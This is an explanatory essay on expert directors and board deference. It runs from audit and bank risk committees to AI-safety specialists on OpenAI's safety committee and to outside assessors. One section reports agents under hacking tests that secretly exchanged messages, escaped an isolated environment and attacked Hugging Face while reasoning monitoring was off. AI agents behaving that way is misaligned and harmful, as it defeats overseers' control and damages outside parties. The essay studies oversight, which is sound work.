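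The SEC's rule makes it optional to name more than one expert, so researchers could use a lottery to decide which companies name a second. They would recruit companies whose committees have one designated expert and another member who also qualifies. Naming that member wouldn't change who sits on the committee, so any consistent difference in how much the remaining members read and how many questions they ask would come from the second designation.

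Such a study would also have to track the accounts, because the other members' reading less is over-deference only if the committee's decisions get worse. The evidence for over-deference would be strong if those members also raised fewer problems that turned out to be real, and the accountant didn't catch the ones they missed.

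## What happened when bank boards relied on risk committees and bankers?

American banks that had to set up a risk committee did not become measurably safer. Banks that chose to have one had fewer bad loans when more of the committee's members understood risk. Small American banks with many bankers on the board failed more often in uncertain conditions. Large German banks with less competent boards lost more in the financial crisis. None of these studies tested whether having a single risk expert makes the other directors less careful.

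### One member with experience

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after a financial crisis that many people blamed partly on poor governance at large banks. The Act requires large banks to have a risk committee. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, wrote the detailed rule for bank holding companies, which own banks.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires at least one committee member to have experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The chair must be independent, which rules out anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years. The committee must meet at least once a quarter, keep full records, and review reports from the chief risk officer, who oversees the company's risk controls. That officer needs the same kind of experience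 as the expert member and reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

The SEC lets a company explain why its audit committee has no financial expert, but the Federal Reserve requires a risk expert on the risk committee. Its rule does not require the company to name the expert publicly or have the expert chair the committee, and it sets no standard of knowledge for the other members. Members without a background in risk can still defer to both their experienced colleague and the chief risk officer, whose work they are supposed to oversee.

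The rule originally covered publicly traded companies with at least $10 billion in assets, according to the older text in LegalFix's *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies*. In November 2019 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold to $50 billion, alongside the wider changes in its *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019). It was still $50 billion on 16 July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* (2026). Companies with $100 billion or more have a parallel requirement.

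The size threshold may change. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve planned to raise the size at which tougher standards begin. In testimony published on 30 November, its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said it was still developing a proposal to update the dollar thresholds in its own regulations. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the thresholds would then change every five years with inflation and economic growth. It is unclear whether the plan covers risk committees.

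Researchers have mostly studied the mandate at the old $10 billion threshold, so their results include many banks that would be exempt today.

### When does a bank need a risk committee?

A bank that mainly lends to local families and small firms can judge much of its risk from figures its audit committee already checks, such as how many borrowers have stopped paying. A bank that trades derivatives, contracts whose value depends on things like interest rates or share prices, also needs forecasts of what it might lose. One common forecast is value at risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $20 million at the 99 percent level, it expects to lose more than $20 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

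There is no standard rulebook for such forecasts, so directors need time and knowledge to decide whether to believe them. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues argue that once a bank becomes complex enough, having a few qualified directors do this work in a committee is more efficient. They expect the committee to be most useful at large, complex banks with little spare capital to absorb a mistake.

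They don't expect it to make every bank less risky. A board that trusts its risk figures may sensibly decide to take more risk. What a good committee should prevent is excessive risk, which they define as risk that shareholders aren't adequately paid for. They measure this with the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (return on the bank's shares − risk-free return) / standard deviation of the return on the shares

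Suppose a bank's shares return 8 percent a year with a standard deviation of 20 percent, while safe government debt returns 3 percent. The ratio of the shares' extra return to their standard deviation is 0.25. If the bank takes on riskier loans that raise the standard deviation to 25 percent without raising the return, the ratio falls to 0.20. A committee that stopped those loans would bring the ratio back up.

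The banks that had risk committees before the law required them broadly fit this account. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets had one. Among banks of all sizes, those that were larger, more complex or had less capital were more likely to have a committee, although the result for size and complexity disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

Stulz and colleagues found that, when they considered all factors together, boards with more financial expertise were less likely to have a risk committee. They suggest that such boards can deal with risk in full meetings. If so, some banks could avoid relying on a few specialists because enough of their directors could follow the discussion themselves.

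### Did risk committees make banks safer?

Stulz and colleagues found that large banks with a risk committee in 2006 did no better during the financial crisis, in 2007 and 2008, than large banks without one. The banks with committees had no fewer bad loans, no smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market and no better Sharpe ratios, and their return on assets was lower. But the comparison used only 77 observations, each covering one bank for one year, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

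The researchers then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018, comparing each bank before and after it set up a risk committee. They treated committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as forced. They measured risk expertise as the share of committee members who had served on another company's risk committee, worked elsewhere as a finance chief or treasurer, or earned an MBA or a master's degree in finance. The table shows the statistically significant results.

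| What changed | Voluntary committees | Forced committees |
|---|---|---|
| The bank set up a committee | Smaller losses on the worst days, but more volatile shares and lower returns | No significant change |
| The committee had more risk expertise | Fewer bad loans and a higher Sharpe ratio | Larger loan losses, but higher returns on assets and equity |

At the banks with voluntary committees, risk expertise on the committee was linked to a much lower level of bad loans. In 2006, bad loans at banks with committees averaged 0.5 percent of assets. Having a committee where half the members had risk expertise, rather than none, was associated with a level 0.25 percentage points lower.

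By the same arithmetic, one expert on a committee of five would be associated with a reduction of 0.1 points. But the calculation assumes the same reduction for every additional expert. It can't show whether one expert provides most of the benefit or a committee needs two or three who can question each other, so it offers little guidance on the Federal Reserve's minimum of one. An MBA is also a much lower standard of expertise than experience managing risk at a large financial firm.

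Banks that chose to have an expert committee probably differed from the others in other ways too. Their managers may already have taken risk more seriously, which would reduce bad loans with or without a committee. This could also explain why expertise did not have the same benefits at the banks that acted only after the law changed. Those banks had larger loan losses and higher returns, which suggests that they took more risk.

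Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen (2024) studied the effect of the mandate more directly, in research that Stulz and colleagues summarise. They compared banks with assets just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which were probably similar except that only the larger ones had to have a committee. They also compared changes in risk at banks that had to create a committee with changes at banks that already had one. Neither comparison showed that the mandate reduced risk.

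By 2018, 54 percent of the banks below $10 billion in the sample of Stulz and colleagues had a risk committee anyway, which weakens a comparison around the threshold. Still, two methods with different weaknesses led to the same result, so the mandate is unlikely to have made banks much safer. It is harder to say why because, as with accountants on audit committees, less effort from the other directors could hide a real benefit.

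### What the chairs said

In 2017, Stulz's team interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees, 14 of them at banks. None of them wanted to give their committee's work back to the audit committee. Several said the two committees need different skills, and many wanted members with varied backgrounds.

The chairs described an active role. All 18 who answered the question said their main contact in the company was the chief risk officer, and most both met and telephoned that officer. Some chairs also met the bank's regulators. A chair who hears about problems from the risk officer does not have to wait for the chief executive to mention them. Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees did more than rubber-stamp managers' proposals.

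The chairs also reported little conflict. They rated how often their committee disagreed with management over risk policy at 1.7 out of 5, where 1 meant "never". They rated the difficulty of staying sceptical of managers at only 2 out of 5. These figures could mean that managers proposed sensible policies, that chairs settled disagreements before the meeting, or that the committees deferred to the risk officer. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by asking how often the committee changed a policy after a member objected.

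Committees had limited time for anything regulators hadn't asked for. Their chairs estimated that regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections, took up an average of 54 percent of meeting time. The researchers used two AI models to assess whether the transcripts from the 14 banks showed enough time left for new risks. Among the transcripts with clear evidence, one model classified the time as sufficient in 38 percent and the other in 75 percent, so this part of the study doesn't settle the question.

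The interviews are better evidence about chairs than about committees. A chair who speaks to the risk officer every week can be well informed while the other members know only what comes up in meetings. Chairs also have some reason to describe their committees as diligent, even when researchers promise them anonymity.

### What happens to the directors outside the committee?

Stulz's team list as a drawback of risk committees that the other directors may disengage, but they don't measure this. They have data on shares, loans and profits, and they spoke only to chairs. Measuring disengagement would have required, for example, counting the questions about risk that the other directors asked at full board meetings before and after the committee existed.

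Suppose the electric bicycle company has a board of ten, and five of its directors form the battery committee. The other five may reasonably stop reading laboratory tests. But if one of them hears from a shop owner that customers leave their bicycles charging overnight in hallways, she may not realise that the committee needs to know, because she no longer follows its discussions.

*Death by committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021) offers indirect evidence that committees can harm communication. The study covers American public companies in general, not just banks. Boards increasingly gave work to committees made up entirely of outside directors, who are not managers of the company. These committees' share of all director meetings rose from 25 percent in 1996 to 45 percent in 2010.

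They explain this by distinguishing formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A chief executive who sits on a committee has formal authority and a reason to share what she knows. If she attends only as a guest, she can't vote, but she can still influence the decision by choosing what to tell the members. The outside directors then have the right to decide but may have to defer to her, because she knows the business better.

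Adams and colleagues could not observe these conversations, so they looked at what happened when outside directors bought shares in their own companies. Investors usually take such a purchase as good news if they think the director is well informed about the company. When outsider-only committees held more of a company's meetings, the share price reacted less favourably to these purchases, and the directors made worse investments over the following months. The researchers infer that the directors had become less well informed.

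Companies also seem to have made worse decisions. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of work done in outsider-only committees went with a 0.72 percent weaker stock market reaction to the company's acquisition announcements. An increase in delegation as large as the one around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act went with a 2.49 percent fall in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, when the researchers measured delegation by meetings, but only a 0.45 percent fall when they measured it by the committees' stated responsibilities.

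This is some evidence that boards lose information when they divide into committees, but mostly information that managers have and outside directors don't. The study doesn't test whether directors without specialist knowledge defer to an expert colleague. Companies may also have created more committees because they were in trouble, and the researchers are cautious about drawing lessons for policy. A bank could avoid some of the problem by having the risk committee tell the full board which questions it couldn't answer, as well as what it decided.

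### Can a board have too many bankers?

John Almandoz and András Tilcsik studied 1,307 American community banks from 1996 to 2012. In an LSE Business Review summary of their 2016 paper, *When Experts Become Liabilities*, they report no clear overall relationship between the proportion of bankers on a board and the bank's survival. But among banks facing high uncertainty, those with a higher proportion of bankers on their boards were more likely to fail.

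The researchers counted a bank as facing more uncertainty if it was growing fast, lending in unusual markets or competing with many other local banks. The summary doesn't give the size of the increase in failures, so it is hard to judge how much the bankers mattered. A bank with aggressive plans might recruit more bankers to its board, in which case the plans could explain some of the failures.

Almandoz and Tilcsik also interviewed 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants, some of whom described overconfidence. One chief executive said that a board with many bankers tends to "reach for loans a little bit more", because the bankers trust their own experience. IESE Business School's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) reports that another banker boasted that every deal was doable. Directors from other professions could ask for more thorough explanations before they agreed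 to a loan.

The interviews also suggest that boards give bankers a lot of authority. A banker may then feel unable to admit that he doesn't know something, and his colleagues may find it awkward to ask. One chief executive whose board had few bankers said that directors there spoke up freely because they weren't "stepping on anybody's toes". Another said that directors "won't really call each other out" when everyone respects everyone else's ego. The second remark could equally well describe either directors without banking experience deferring to bankers or bankers being polite to each other.

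Almandoz and Tilcsik studied the proportion of bankers on boards, not boards with a single banker. Most boards in their sample had at least two bankers, and the average board had about ten directors. They think experts make each other more rigid and more confident, which can't happen when a board has only one. A lone banker may be more cautious, but nobody else on the board has the training to notice the banker's mistakes.

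A calculation shows how having many bankers on a committee could do little harm in normal times and much more in unfamiliar ones. Suppose five directors vote on whether to make a loan. Bankers are right 80 percent of the time in a familiar market but only 60 percent in an unfamiliar one, because their experience no longer applies. The other directors are right 65 percent of the time in both. The bankers think alike and always vote together, while the other directors' errors are independent.

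| Who decides on the loan | Right in a familiar market | Right in an unfamiliar market |
|---|---|---|
| Three bankers and two other directors | 80% | 60% |
| One banker and four directors who judge for themselves | 81% | 75% |
| One banker and four others, two of whom always follow the banker | 80% | 60% |

The three bankers control the vote, so the committee is only as accurate as one banker. A single banker also controls the vote if two other members follow him or her. So replacing bankers with lawyers and doctors helps only if the new directors use their own judgment.

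The mixed committee's advantage also depends on how well the other directors judge the unfamiliar market. If their accuracy there falls to 55 percent and they judge for themselves, the committee is right only 61 percent of the time, barely better than if they followed the banker. A doctor may be good at asking why a loan to a property developer makes sense, but she will have more trouble with a complicated derivative.

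### Can a board have too few?

Evidence from large German banks points to the opposite danger, a board with too little expertise. Under German law, a bank has a management board that runs it and a separate supervisory board that oversees the managers. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum studied the supervisory boards of 29 banks that each had more than €40 billion in assets in 2007. Banks with more competent boards tended to lose less in the financial crisis. State-owned banks did especially badly, and many of their board members did not understand complex financial products.

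*Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) measures competence with 14 yes-or-no questions about each board member's biography: three about education, six about financial experience and five about management experience. Each "yes" earns a point, and the board's score is the average for all its members.

A lone expert can't raise such an average much. If one member of a ten-person board scores 14 and the other nine score 4, the board averages 5. A board whose members all score 7 has a higher average, although none of them is an outstanding expert. The German result therefore supports spreading competence across a board more than recruiting one very knowledgeable person.

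German law has reflected a similar view since 2009, requiring the members of a bank's supervisory board to have the necessary knowledge, skills and experience "as a whole". Some commenters wanted a similar approach from the SEC, which insisted on an individual expert instead. But the German approach has hardly had a fair test. When Hau and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 for the 17 remaining banks, competence had risen only slightly, and the state-owned banks were still behind. The financial regulator, BaFin, had rejected very few candidates.

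Hau and colleagues also reviewed later studies from other countries, most of which link board competence to better results. But at 20 Chinese banks, directors' financial experience was associated with higher profits, while their education and management experience were associated with lower profits. A study of 40 Indian banks found no clear effect of education.

The researchers accept that a correlation is not direct evidence of a cause, but they find a causal link very plausible because they see no reason why successful banks would pay for competent boards that contributed nothing. However, successful banks may find it easier to attract good directors. State ownership could also explain the correlation in Germany, since politicians may have both appointed unqualified directors and pushed the banks into business they didn't understand.

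The German and American findings are compatible. A community bank that already has two bankers on its board may gain little from another, because it mainly lends to people and firms that a local lawyer on the board may know well. A large bank that holds many complex securities may have almost no directors who can tell whether the managers' risk figures make sense. Its directors have to defer to someone, and if none of their colleagues is qualified, they will probably defer to the managers.

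The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March of that year, found that the bank's growth "far outpaced the abilities of its board of directors and senior management" (quoted in Ndrecka, 2023, in *Economic, Financial, & AI Regulation*). The bank paid more attention to short-term measures of risk and profit than to its long-term exposure.

Some of the danger was not very technical. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and many of its depositors were technology companies with the same kind of investors. When the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold, these customers rushed to withdraw their money. A director with no background in risk management could have asked what would happen if they all became nervous at once. But judging how much the bank might lose on its securities took more expertise, so a more knowledgeable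 board could well have helped.

The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* acknowledges that Federal Reserve staff produced the 2023 review quickly and with a limited scope. In 2026 the consulting firm Starling examined the conduct of the Federal Reserve's supervisors and found that they knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses by March 2022. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that examiners believed it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Starling report an attempt to rewrite history. When Bowman presented the findings in September, the Federal Reserve did not publish the full text.

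Starling's second interim review found that the supervisors had taken substantial action but failed to fix the problems. The review attributed this to a division of responsibility between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks, EconoTimes reports. The supervisors were specialists with access to the bank's records, and they still didn't prevent the collapse. A bank board could fail in the same way if it appointed a risk expert without deciding who must act on the expert's warnings.

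## Would a single AI-safety director weaken an AI company's board?

A single AI-safety director would probably strengthen a board on which nobody else could question the company's researchers. But the other directors might then leave safety to that person, as some legal scholars fear directors do with cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have measured either effect at an AI company. OpenAI's safety committee gained a second specialist in September 2026, which reduces the risk of deference only if its other members can judge between the two.

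### The cybersecurity director

Large American companies used to fill their boards almost entirely with generalists such as former chief executives. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) examines a newer kind of director, whom a company appoints for one narrow subject such as cybersecurity, climate change or product safety. Shapira and Nili read 1,800 proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, from every S&P 500 company and 100 smaller ones in 2016, 2019 and 2022.

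S&P 500 companies listed 25 directors with cybersecurity expertise in 2016 and 723 in 2022, but part of the increase came from changes in how companies reported directors' skills. Of the 570 listings that were new since 2019, 348 appeared because a company had added cybersecurity to its table of directors' skills, 23 because a director had newly claimed the expertise, and 199 because a new director had joined. In their own biographies of directors, the companies described only 275 of the 723 as cybersecurity experts. A director who defers to a colleague listed as having cybersecurity expertise may be relying on someone who knows little more than he does.

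Shapira and Nili argue that even a real expert can weaken a board's oversight of the expert's subject. They blame authority bias, which means giving an opinion more weight than it merits because of who holds it. Once a cybersecurity expert joins, the other directors have less reason to read about the subject and may be less willing to question what the expert says.

People who choose directors, as members of nomination committees or as search consultants, raised this worry unprompted in the researchers' interviews. One said of the cybersecurity expert, "I don't think you can let that director drive the conversation." The researchers also quote a National Association of Corporate Directors publication, which described companies creating a seat for such an expert "with the onus landing on that person to know all and see all".

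The evidence is thin. Shapira and Nili's data cover what companies disclose about directors, not what directors do in meetings. They also conducted six interviews, with people they found through referrals, but use them only to add context. Neither of their two examples involves a lone specialist. In the first, a Delaware court found that the board of Southern Peru, a mining company, had blindly accepted analyses from Goldman Sachs, an outside bank. In the second, a management professor suggested that some Enron directors had deferred to financially sophisticated colleagues, though the Senate's investigation points more to a whole committee deferring to its auditor.

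Their interviewees also saw benefits in having a specialist on the board. An outside consultant leaves when the contract ends, while a director responsible for a subject keeps checking whether the company's policy is up to date. Overconfident managers may also avoid hiring a consultant who could tell them they are wrong, but they can't avoid a director.

One objection to the authority-bias argument is that directors who know nothing about cybersecurity will defer to somebody, and an expert colleague is a better choice than a manager they oversee. Shapira and Nili reply that directors trust a fellow director more than a manager or consultant, so they may defer even more. That may be true, but stronger deference doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. A board that trusts an independent specialist too much could still make better decisions than one that is slightly more sceptical of a manager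 who wants to launch a product.

After the fatal crashes of the 737 Max, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee safety. In a $237 million settlement, Boeing agreed not only to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety, but also to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Shapira and Nili think a specialist is most likely to be useful where the subject is central to the business, as safety is at Boeing. An AI-safety director at a company that builds the most advanced models would be in a similar position.

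### The rule that the SEC dropped

In *Expert Directors*, Edwards (2019) argues for specialists on the grounds that a board's main difficulty is often the time and effort directors need to find out what is happening and understand it. Experts save the most time and effort when a risk is hard to quantify and potentially catastrophic, and when a typical director can't tell whether managers are handling it reasonably. He thinks cybersecurity meets these conditions. AI safety seems to meet them at least as well.

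One of his examples is Apple, which appointed Mickey Drexler, the head of the clothing chain Gap, to its board when it decided to open its own shops. The other directors lacked the retail experience to evaluate the plan or help with it, but they could draw on Drexler's.

Edwards writes that an expert's knowledge "substitutes for more costly information gathering and analysis". A board gains if a safety director's knowledge spares colleagues ten hours of reading that would have taught them little, but the same substitution harms the board if it replaces the ten minutes in which a colleague would have noticed that nobody had tested the final version of a model.

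In March 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose which of their directors, if any, had expertise in cybersecurity. The requirement would have been a counterpart to the rule on audit committee financial experts. Edwards notes that a group of senators had introduced similar bills in 2017 and 2019. According to Shapira and Nili, many companies created a board seat for a cybersecurity expert before the SEC had decided on the proposal.

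The SEC dropped this part of the proposal in July 2023, after critical comments. In its final rule, it explained that managers largely design and run a company's cybersecurity, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee them without technical expertise. This is an argument that boards can manage without a specialist, not that a specialist makes colleagues careless.

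The SEC's reasoning is less convincing for AI safety. A generalist can ask whether the company follows established security practices and whether outsiders have tried to break in. She will find it much harder to judge a claim that a new model won't deceive its testers, because researchers disagree about how to check.

### Who is on OpenAI's safety committee?

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, four directors sat on it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, along with five of the company's own technical and policy experts (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee later that year, which observers saw as making it more independent.

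OpenAI's safety panel had four members by November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). The chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) described his research as mainly about AI safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and robustness. It also listed him as chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, an AI security startup. These roles sound paid and could affect his independence, or they could simply keep him informed.

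The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter was the only specialist in AI safety but not the only expert. Nakasone knows far more than most computer scientists about foreign hackers, and Seligman knows far more than they do about a company's legal duties. On paper, the committee was more like the murder-mystery groups, in which each member had an area of expertise, than a group of laypeople with one expert.

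But Kolter stood out in other ways. His committee's role was central to the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, and O'Brien notes that the memorandum with California's attorney general named only him and the attorney general. Kolter was also the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't sit on the company's board, although he could attend its meetings as an observer. His colleagues might therefore defer to him as the person who both understood the models and had the fewest divided loyalties.

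The committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. It gets much of its information from the people it oversees. In 2024 OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and makes recommendations to those leaders. A specialist on the committee can notice when a briefing leaves out a test it should include, whereas a lawyer or a general might not know that the test exists.

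Not For Private Gain (2026), a September report critical of OpenAI's governance, quotes Kolter's testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. So the committee doesn't simply approve whatever managers bring it. The testimony doesn't show whether Kolter raised all the concerns himself or his colleagues found some of them, which would be the best evidence of whether they still think for themselves.

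### What could a non-specialist have asked?

An incident in July 2026 shows which questions need a specialist. During tests of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks) had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them took part in the attack.

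Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen this. Staff had noticed agents communicating as early as May. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. The software that normally monitors the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests.

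Judging how dangerous the messages were took expertise, but a retired general without it could have asked whether anything was monitoring the tests and why the company was restarting them three days after a crash. Enron's directors could likewise have counted the Raptors on a two-page list.

But directors can only ask about events they know of. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems, and if nobody did, deference did not cause the failure. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the Foundation had staff to help the committee, whose members all work part time. A shortage of staff and time makes a specialist more valuable, because she can pick the right ten pages out of a thousand, but it also makes the other members more tempted to read only what she recommends.

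### Paul Christiano and the footnote

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter would continue to chair. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has since worked for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models.

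Christiano's recusal does not stop him from examining OpenAI's models as a member of the committee. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself "As a Senior Technical Advisor" from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his title at the government centre, not at OpenAI, so the recusal covers his government work. If it also covered his committee work, he would have almost nothing to do there, since the committee deals only with OpenAI.

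Because of the recusal, Christiano can no longer help the government's centre evaluate models from any company, including OpenAI's competitors. The centre, an outside evaluator, has partly lost a specialist to OpenAI's committee.

Christiano is a nonvoting observer on the company's board, so like Kolter he is a director only of the nonprofit. The restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year, and shortly before he was appointed, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still hadn't named one. His appointment seems to meet that requirement.

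Christiano is unlikely to reassure his colleagues just to please managers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, though he stresses that these are rough personal estimates. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

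These views could make his approval especially persuasive. If someone so worried supports a release, his colleagues may reasonably take that as strong evidence that the model won't escape human control. His support is much weaker evidence about other risks, such as the model's effect on teenagers' mental health, which Kolter has listed among the committee's concerns. His colleagues would defer too much if they stopped asking about those risks too.

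### How much does a second specialist help?

Combining everyone's judgment in the best way made the battery committee only about 2 percentage points more accurate than always following the chemist. Suppose a safety committee has the same numbers, except that a second specialist, also right 80 percent of the time, replaces one of the four members who are right 65 percent of the time.

This committee does best if it follows the specialists when they agree and lets a majority of the other three decide when they don't. The specialists agree 68 percent of the time, and when they do, they are right 94 percent of the time. When they disagree, the majority of the other three is right about 72 percent of the time. Overall, the committee is right 87 percent of the time.

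But if the other three always side with the chair, or toss a coin whenever the specialists disagree, the committee is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as without the second specialist. A second specialist improves these decisions only if somebody can judge between the two. By this calculation, the other members' own judgment now adds about 7 percentage points to the committee's accuracy instead of 2.

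A real committee can also delay the release and ask for more tests when its specialists disagree. Members who can't tell which specialist is right can still see that the question is open, whereas a lone specialist would have given them only one confident answer.

The benefit also depends on the specialists making different mistakes. Kolter's work on robustness and Christiano's on alignment overlap, but the two men have had different careers and may worry about different things. If they had trained together and trusted the same tests, they would disagree less often, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

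### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has a board of directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created the Trust to elect a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. The Trust can therefore influence who oversees safety, but electing directors does not itself involve examining models.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a designated expert is a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models need, this officer and the chief executive decided whether the safeguards were good enough and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they had decided. Directors who defer in such an arrangement are deferring to management, and a safety specialist on the board could tell them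 when to disagree.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board also oversees Google's search engine, advertising and many other businesses. DeepMind has relied on internal safety councils led by its executives. If Alphabet's board had an AI-safety specialist, AI safety would compete with every other subject for the board's attention, and the other directors would have more reason to leave it to the specialist.

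METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has looked at some of these risks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Do outside assessors give directors a second source?

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026)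 says Anthropic can't veto those conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with a narrower pilot. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

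The terms of embedded assessments vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and controls what it writes, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

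The most important term for the directors is that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns straight to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. Seligman, for example, could then compare Transluce's account with what managers told her and ask about any differences, even if she couldn't run the tests herself.

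METR has shown that an assessor can disagree with a company in a way directors could use. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. A director with no training in AI could take that finding to management and ask for the missing support.

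An assessor can also become one more authority to defer to, especially when readers can't see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment on evidence that, by its own account, often "had multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic's directors would be in the same position if they saw only the public version.

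Another limit is that a company can decide which questions its assessors examine. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published the areas and principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time for it to fix problems before publication. Suppose the electric bicycle company hired an outside laboratory but sent it only batteries from the old factory. The laboratory would confirm the chemist's opinion without testing the part that might be wrong, and the committee would become more confident in that opinion.

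The specialists also come from a small field. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and Apollo Research has done joint research with OpenAI. Even if none of them is biased, the specialists may share assumptions about which tests matter, so directors should give agreement between Christiano and METR somewhat less weight than two independent opinions.

Directors can also learn from the company's own researchers. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argued that people who work on safety see risks first, and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. If they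 are right that former colleagues are afraid to speak, the committee will hear less from staff and depend more on its two specialists and on briefings from managers.

### AI safety has no audited accounts

The financial expert on an audit committee works with settled accounting rules and audited figures. Another accountant can usually tell whether a company has recorded a debt correctly. If the committee misses a serious error, the company may have to correct its accounts in public. Even under these conditions, researchers have struggled to establish whether financial experts improve oversight.

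AI safety has few such standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines risk tiers for each kind of danger, and some of the tiers are fairly concrete. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. But deciding whether a model has reached a tier involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, and OpenAI expects they may change substantially.

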